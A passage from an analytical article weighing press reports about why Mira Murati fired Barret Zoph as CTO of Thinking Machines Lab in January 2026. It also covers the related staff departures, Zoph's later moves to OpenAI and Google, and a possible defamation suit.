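A chief technology officer wouldn't normally need to ask for this power, because technical decisions are the main part of the job. But Zoph had returned in July to a smaller role, so his colleagues may have been asking Murati to restore authority he had lost. That would probably have meant changing which researchers reported to him. Her question then makes sense as a reply that he hadn't done enough with the responsibilities he already had. He could have answered that he couldn't get much done without the authority to make decisions, but The Independent's summary doesn't include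 his reply.

It's also unclear how much the three men still hoped to stay, since by Simo's account OpenAI was already recruiting. They may have been giving Murati a last chance to change how she ran the company, or they may have mostly decided to leave and felt free to ask for a lot. Zoph may have been closer to leaving than the other two. People often negotiate with their current employer while talking to a new one, so OpenAI's interest doesn't prove that the request was insincere. Either way, three senior people wanted Murati to hand more power to a man whose work she was criticizing.

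She doesn't seem to have expected all three to leave. The Decoder, summarizing The Information, wrote that she was reportedly surprised when Metz and Schoenholz resigned during the all-hands. If so, the three probably had not threatened on Monday to quit as a group, and she may have thought she could fire Zoph and keep the other two. She may also have known they might leave and been surprised only that they announced it during the meeting.

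The reports place only four people in the meeting, and three of them had gone to OpenAI by the time the Times and the Journal published their accounts. The reporters must have relied on one or more of the four, or on people the four had told. The Journal described an argument over Zoph's authority, while the Times focused more on the company's direction and the lack of a deal. In these accounts, Zoph asks for power while his boss doubts his work, and Murati runs a company that is behind its competitors and short of investors. Since neither side looks good, the reporters may have heard from both, but that is a guess.

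### Why other people left

Much of the reporting about the company's problems explains why people quit but not why Murati fired Zoph. A researcher might leave because Meta pays better or has more chips, but neither would be a reason for Murati to fire her chief technology officer.

Kahn and Goldman thought pay was probably one reason for the departures. Young AI companies can offer shares that might eventually be worth a fortune, but they can't match the cash that Google, Meta and OpenAI pay. Google and Meta had also given some researchers stock they could sell within months. OpenAI and Anthropic had talked about going public within a year or two, which would let their employees sell shares much sooner than people at Thinking Machines probably could. The former OpenAI researcher said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and described OpenAI's offers as "insane packages".

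Limited access to computing power may have been another reason. The biggest AI companies have spent billions on data centers and buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers. A company like Thinking Machines has few customers to serve, so it can devote most of its chips to research, but it may struggle to get enough chips. Kahn and Goldman described this as a general problem for young AI companies and did not report that anyone had left Thinking Machines because of it.

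They also saw a possible clue in the jobs OpenAI gave the three men. Zoph would report to Simo, who ran products, rather than to Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, which might mean that the group wanted to do more product work than Thinking Machines had allowed. Zoph went on to run OpenAI's business with corporate customers, according to 机器之心. But he left after five months and announced that he would work on reinforcement learning and post-training at Google, so his later career doesn't show a lasting preference for products over research. The former OpenAI researcher suggested that Simo got involved because she saw a chance to disrupt Murati's fundraising by hiring away well-known staff. If she did, OpenAI had its own reason to recruit the men, whatever they thought of Murati's plans.

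Departures continued after the January dispute. In March, researcher Devendra Chaplot left for Elon Musk's xAI (The Next Web, 2026). By May, 13 of the 42 people on the founding team had left, according to Business Insider (2026), which pointed to large offers from competitors and to early employees receiving their first shares. Startup employees usually earn their shares over several years and often get none until they have worked for a full year. If Thinking Machines used such a schedule and the year began when the company was founded in February 2025, people who left in the spring could keep some shares. Anyone who left in mid-January would have been a few weeks short, so receiving first shares can't explain why Metz and Schoenholz quit when they did.

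Over the same period, the company grew to more than 150 employees. Schulman, another co-founder, was still its chief scientist in April. So not every co-founder left over the frustration that the Times described, though some who stayed may have shared it.

Losing co-founders to bigger companies was also common in the industry. Daniel Gross had left Safe Superintelligence, the startup he founded with Ilya Sutskever, for Meta. Axios had suggested in October 2025 that investors should demand stricter terms to keep founders from leaving. It would not have been surprising if Zoph had resigned to join OpenAI, but that does not explain why Murati fired him.

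### Does the dispute explain the firing?

The dispute over control fits the timing of Zoph's firing better than the relationship or his output does, because Murati fired him two days after he and two colleagues asked her to give him more power. She also had Chintala ready to replace him by Wednesday afternoon, so she had presumably decided before the all-hands began.

The timing can't separate the argument over power from the other possible triggers that Monday, including Zoph's reported remark that he might leave.

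If Wired's reporting is right, a suspected leak of confidential information probably did not prompt the firing. A source with direct knowledge told Wired that Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI. Wired also reported that the company raised its concerns about confidential information internally around the time it learned of that move. The same source attributed the firing to the alleged misconduct and its aftermath, not to a disagreement over strategy.

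The dispute also helps explain why three people left together. They had been making the same case to Murati, and she had not accepted it. But OpenAI had jobs for all three, and they might have taken them even if they had been content with her plans.

The dispute doesn't explain well why Murati fired only Zoph. Metz and Schoenholz were also unhappy with the company's direction, and they supported Zoph's request in the same meeting. Both were still employees when the all-hands began, and they resigned. If Murati had been punishing people for disagreeing with her, she could have fired all three.

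She may have singled out Zoph because he would have gained power, and hoped that the others would accept her authority once he was gone. In that case, the dispute would still have been about control. But she had also criticized his work, and may have lost trust in him because he denied the relationship. A chief executive might tolerate either weak work or open dissent alone from a co-founder, but lose patience when she believes the same person is responsible for both.

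## Zoph's denial and OpenAI's support for him

Zoph told the Wall Street Journal that Thinking Machines fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company." He said the company had never cited to him "any performance reasons or any unethical conduct on my part" as the reason for his termination, and he called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory." The Independent quoted the statement eight days after the firing. Until then he had said very little in public. His first post after the firing, reproduced by Benzinga (2026), was "Super excited to join the team!", and he had not answered several requests for comment from Wired.

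### What Zoph did and didn't deny

Zoph said the company fired him only after it learned he was leaving. The word "only" suggests that the news caused the firing, but he didn't say so outright. He also didn't say whether he told Murati himself or she heard it from someone else.

When Zoph spoke about reasons, he meant the reason Thinking Machines gave him for his dismissal, not every complaint it had ever made. The Journal also reported that Murati asked him on 12 January why he hadn't been doing his job. That report would be hard to reconcile with The Independent's paraphrase of Zoph, which has him saying that the company never cited performance issues to him. It is compatible with his quoted words, because the company could have complained about his work that day and fired him two days later without giving a reason.

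The same goes for Zoph's relationship with a colleague. According to the Journal's sources, he told Murati that the woman had manipulated him into it. He did not repeat this in the quoted statement, and The Independent includes no reply from her. If the sources are right, Zoph knew long before January that his boss was unhappy about his conduct, but it could still be true that nobody told him this was why he was fired.

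The meaning of "false and defamatory" is less clear. A defamatory statement is, roughly, a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. Taken literally, Zoph's words mean that the company did not cite those reasons to him. Many readers probably thought he was denying the misconduct itself, and he may have meant both. The quoted statement doesn't mention the alleged leak of confidential information, but little can be inferred from that, because someone who might end up in court against a former employer has good reason to say as little as possible.

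### What the company told him and what it told its staff

Murati reportedly told her staff that Zoph's performance and conduct were among the reasons for firing him. Zoph says the company never gave him those reasons, which could be true even if Murati gave them to her staff.

Suppose Murati fired Zoph in a five-minute call, telling him that his job ended that day and that the paperwork would follow. Companies often keep such conversations short because anything a manager says can become evidence in a lawsuit. An hour later, she had to face about 100 employees who had just lost their chief technology officer and wanted to know why. If she had refused to answer, they would have made up their own explanations, so she had a reason to tell them more than she told him.

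The two accounts would conflict if the company had sent Zoph a termination letter citing poor performance or misconduct, or if a witness had heard Murati give him those reasons. None of the reports describes such a letter or witness. Zoph's denial is fairly believable on this narrow point, because making it on the record would have been a foolish risk if the company had a document that disproved it. The Independent asked Thinking Machines for comment and its article carries no rebuttal, but this is weak evidence because companies rarely argue in public about why they fired someone.

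If Zoph is right, he has a legitimate grievance whatever he did. Murati would have given his colleagues damaging reasons for the firing that she had not given him, and he would have had no chance to answer them before they reached the press. But his statement doesn't establish whether those were her real reasons. An employer may withhold a sincere reason to avoid an argument, or a weak one because the employee could easily rebut it.

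### The Simo memo

Fidji Simo gave OpenAI's employees a similar account in a memo on the day of the firing. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was "considering leaving", and that Murati "fired him today." Kahn and Goldman quoted the passage from Bloomberg's report on the memo. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about Zoph's ethics.

Simo wrote this before any outlet had reported the relationship and about a week before Zoph's statement appeared, so he can't have come up with the timing as a defense against the more embarrassing stories. But her memo is not a second eyewitness account. She was reportedly not at the 12 January meeting, and she was hiring three of the four people who were. She presumably heard about it from one of them, most likely Zoph.

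"Considering leaving" may also understate how far Zoph's plans had got, since OpenAI had settled who would report to whom by Wednesday afternoon. He may have decided more by Monday than he told Murati. That would be normal for someone without a signed offer, though it would infuriate a boss who learned the rest two days later. Or he may have been undecided on Monday and chosen OpenAI because he was fired.

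It is unclear what Simo meant by "We do not share these concerns". OpenAI may have looked into the allegations and found nothing to support them, known roughly what they were and not thought them serious, or simply trusted Zoph. None of the reports describes an inquiry. Simo wrote on the same day that Robison published the "unethical conduct" claim, so she had at most a few hours to look into the published claim. OpenAI could have checked Zoph's references earlier, while recruiting him, but it could hardly have asked Murati about him without revealing its plan to hire him.

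OpenAI knew Zoph well. He had worked there for about two years, and the Journal's sources said his relationship with the colleague began there. She has reportedly gone back to OpenAI too. Some people at OpenAI may therefore have known more about the relationship than most outsiders, but they would have been much less likely to know what he had told Murati about it or how much work he had done in the autumn.

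Simo also had an obvious interest in defending Zoph, since her memo was meant to welcome him. But OpenAI was taking a risk by hiring him, because he would soon know its plans. Simo was probably sincere, but her memo is better evidence of OpenAI's beliefs about Zoph's conduct than of the conduct itself.

### What Murati knew when she fired him

Wired's source claims that Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI. This does not necessarily contradict Zoph and Simo, because Murati could have known that he might leave without knowing where he would go.

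| What Murati might have known | Had she learned it before she fired him? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph was considering leaving | Yes, on Monday | The Simo memo |
| Zoph would leave | Yes, but he gives no date | Zoph's statement |
| Zoph was going to OpenAI | No | Wired's source |
| Metz and Schoenholz would quit during the all-hands | Probably not, since it reportedly caught her off guard | The Decoder, summarizing The Information |

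All four rows could be true. If they are, Murati knew on Wednesday morning that she might lose her chief technology officer, but not that OpenAI had hired him or that two colleagues would quit within hours.

However, Woo and Palazzolo's source said Murati told the staff at the all-hands that she had fired Zoph partly for speaking with competitors. If so, she knew about at least some of his conversations by then. She may have known only about Meta, which he had also approached. She may also have learned about OpenAI after dismissing him but before speaking to the staff. The reports don't give the hour of his dismissal.

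In August, Shopifreaks published a stronger version of Zoph's account, in which Murati acted only after he had "given notice" that he was leaving for another job. Neither Simo's memo nor Zoph's quoted statement says that he had told the company he was resigning. The newsletter names no source for the claim, so it is probably a loose paraphrase.

Wired's source may not have been neutral either. The source described what the company's leadership believed about Zoph, and people sympathetic to Murati would rather say that she fired him over his conduct than that OpenAI had poached him. But the source's claim, as reported, is compatible with the conversation Simo described. Wired's article includes both versions and reports no denial from Thinking Machines that Zoph talked on Monday about leaving. The company declined to comment.

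If Zoph is right about the order of events, the news of his plans probably triggered the firing, but that doesn't explain why Murati reacted this way. She may have wanted to cut off his access to the company's research before he joined a competitor. She may have tolerated work she considered poor because she didn't want to lose another co-founder, and stopped once he was likely to leave anyway. Or she may have been angry and looked for a reason afterward. Her complaints would be a pretext only if she didn't believe them or if they played no part in her decision.

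The coverage describes Andrew Tulloch as having left for Meta, not as having been fired. So Murati doesn't seem to have dismissed every co-founder who wanted to work for a competitor, and something else may have counted against Zoph. She may also have treated him differently because he ran the technical side of the company, or because he had raised the possibility of leaving without resigning. The comparison makes it somewhat less likely that Zoph's plans were the whole explanation, but it is only one case, and little is known about how Tulloch told her he was leaving.

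### A resignation turned into a dismissal?

Siegler speculated that Thinking Machines had used "the old 'you can't quit, you're fired!' maneuver". This explanation is appealing because it assumes little. If Zoph spoke up about leaving on Monday and lost his job on Wednesday, it plausibly accounts for the firing without supposing that he leaked anything. But Siegler wrote it before the reports about the relationship, and when he added those reports on 17 January, he did not say whether they changed his view of the firing.

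The reports should weaken Zoph's theory somewhat. If they are right, Murati had grievances going back to the summer, so she didn't need to invent one on the Tuesday. But they don't rule his theory out, because an employer with old grievances can still fire someone mainly to act before they can quit.

Announcing first let Murati name a new chief technology officer before OpenAI said anything, so the public first heard of a change that she had made. If that was her aim, it didn't work for long. By evening, the coverage was about OpenAI taking three of her senior people, and reporters were asking what Zoph had done.

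A harsher version of this theory, that people close to Thinking Machines deliberately set out to smear him, remains a suspicion because the reports identify no one who coordinated the leaks. Anonymous sources passed damaging claims to reporters within hours, and the claim about confidential information came with no details he could answer. But Murati had just spoken to the whole company, and any employee who was upset or knew a reporter could have passed on what she said without anybody organizing it. The day after the firing, The Information's newsletter set out the two companies' versions and, with the words "Whatever the truth is", left open which was correct.

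### Zoph leaves OpenAI and joins Google

OpenAI put Zoph in charge of its push to sell AI to businesses, an important job because the company wanted more revenue from corporate customers before a planned stock market listing. On 19 June, The Verge reported that he was leaving after five months. OpenAI confirmed his departure, and he posted a goodbye message on the company's Slack, according to Field (2026), in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. Neither OpenAI nor Zoph gave a reason. A few days later, WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) described the January allegations as background, not a proven cause of his exit.

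Zoph had now left a second company within six months, but none of these reports describes OpenAI as having fired him or complained about his work, so his exit alone is weak evidence that Murati had been right about him. It could also have ordinary explanations. He had spent most of his career in research and was now running a sales organization. Simo, who had hired him and defended him, had been on medical leave since April, as Stanciuc reported, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had taken over product strategy. Fortune (2026) lists three other executives who announced their departures in April, including Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications. No source has tied any of these circumstances to Zoph's exit.

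On 26 August, Zoph said he was joining Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research group (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, Reuters). According to 凤凰网, Google spokesperson Thomas Schoenfelder welcomed his expertise in post-training and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

This doesn't vindicate Zoph either. Google had employed him for six years and knew what he could do. 机器之心 notes that during that time he was first author of two widely cited papers on neural architecture search, which uses software rather than people to find good designs for AI models. Google also needed researchers. Shopifreaks names Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper among its recent losses. A company in that position might hire a strong researcher even if it thought Murati's complaints had some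 merit, and these reports don't say whether Google looked into the complaints.

Coverage of Zoph's later moves adds little about January. Field wrote that he left Thinking Machines abruptly "after reports of alleged misconduct" involving a relationship, but the reports about the relationship came out after he was fired. 凤凰网 attributed his departure to a disagreement with Murati. Both accounts briefly summarize old reporting and don't provide further confirmation.

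### No public resolution

Neither Zoph nor Murati seems to have said much about the firing since. 机器之心 pointed out that Zoph's post announcing his move to Google didn't mention the dispute. In the same article, it counted at least four accounts of the firing and found none that everyone involved accepted. In June, Murati made her first public appearance in 18 months. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) summarizes her remarks and mentions her company's new models, Altman's firing in 2023 and the lack of structural checks on AI, but not Zoph. Field reports that she also testified in a trial involving OpenAI that she couldn't trust everything Altman said, but doesn't report any testimony about Zoph.

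Zoph's use of the word "defamatory" sounded like a warning that he might sue. As of early December 2026, a general web search turns up no report of a lawsuit over the firing. That is weak evidence that none exists, because such a search can easily miss a court filing that no reporter noticed and would probably miss a private arbitration or confidential settlement. It could also miss a correction that a news outlet quietly added to an old article.

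Even if Zoph has not sued, that isn't an admission. California generally allows one year to bring a defamation claim, so if its law applies, he could still sue over the original statements until about mid-January 2027. A lawsuit might reveal the termination letter, if there was one, and the exact words Murati used with her staff. It would probably also reveal much about his private life, which may be reason enough for him not to sue.
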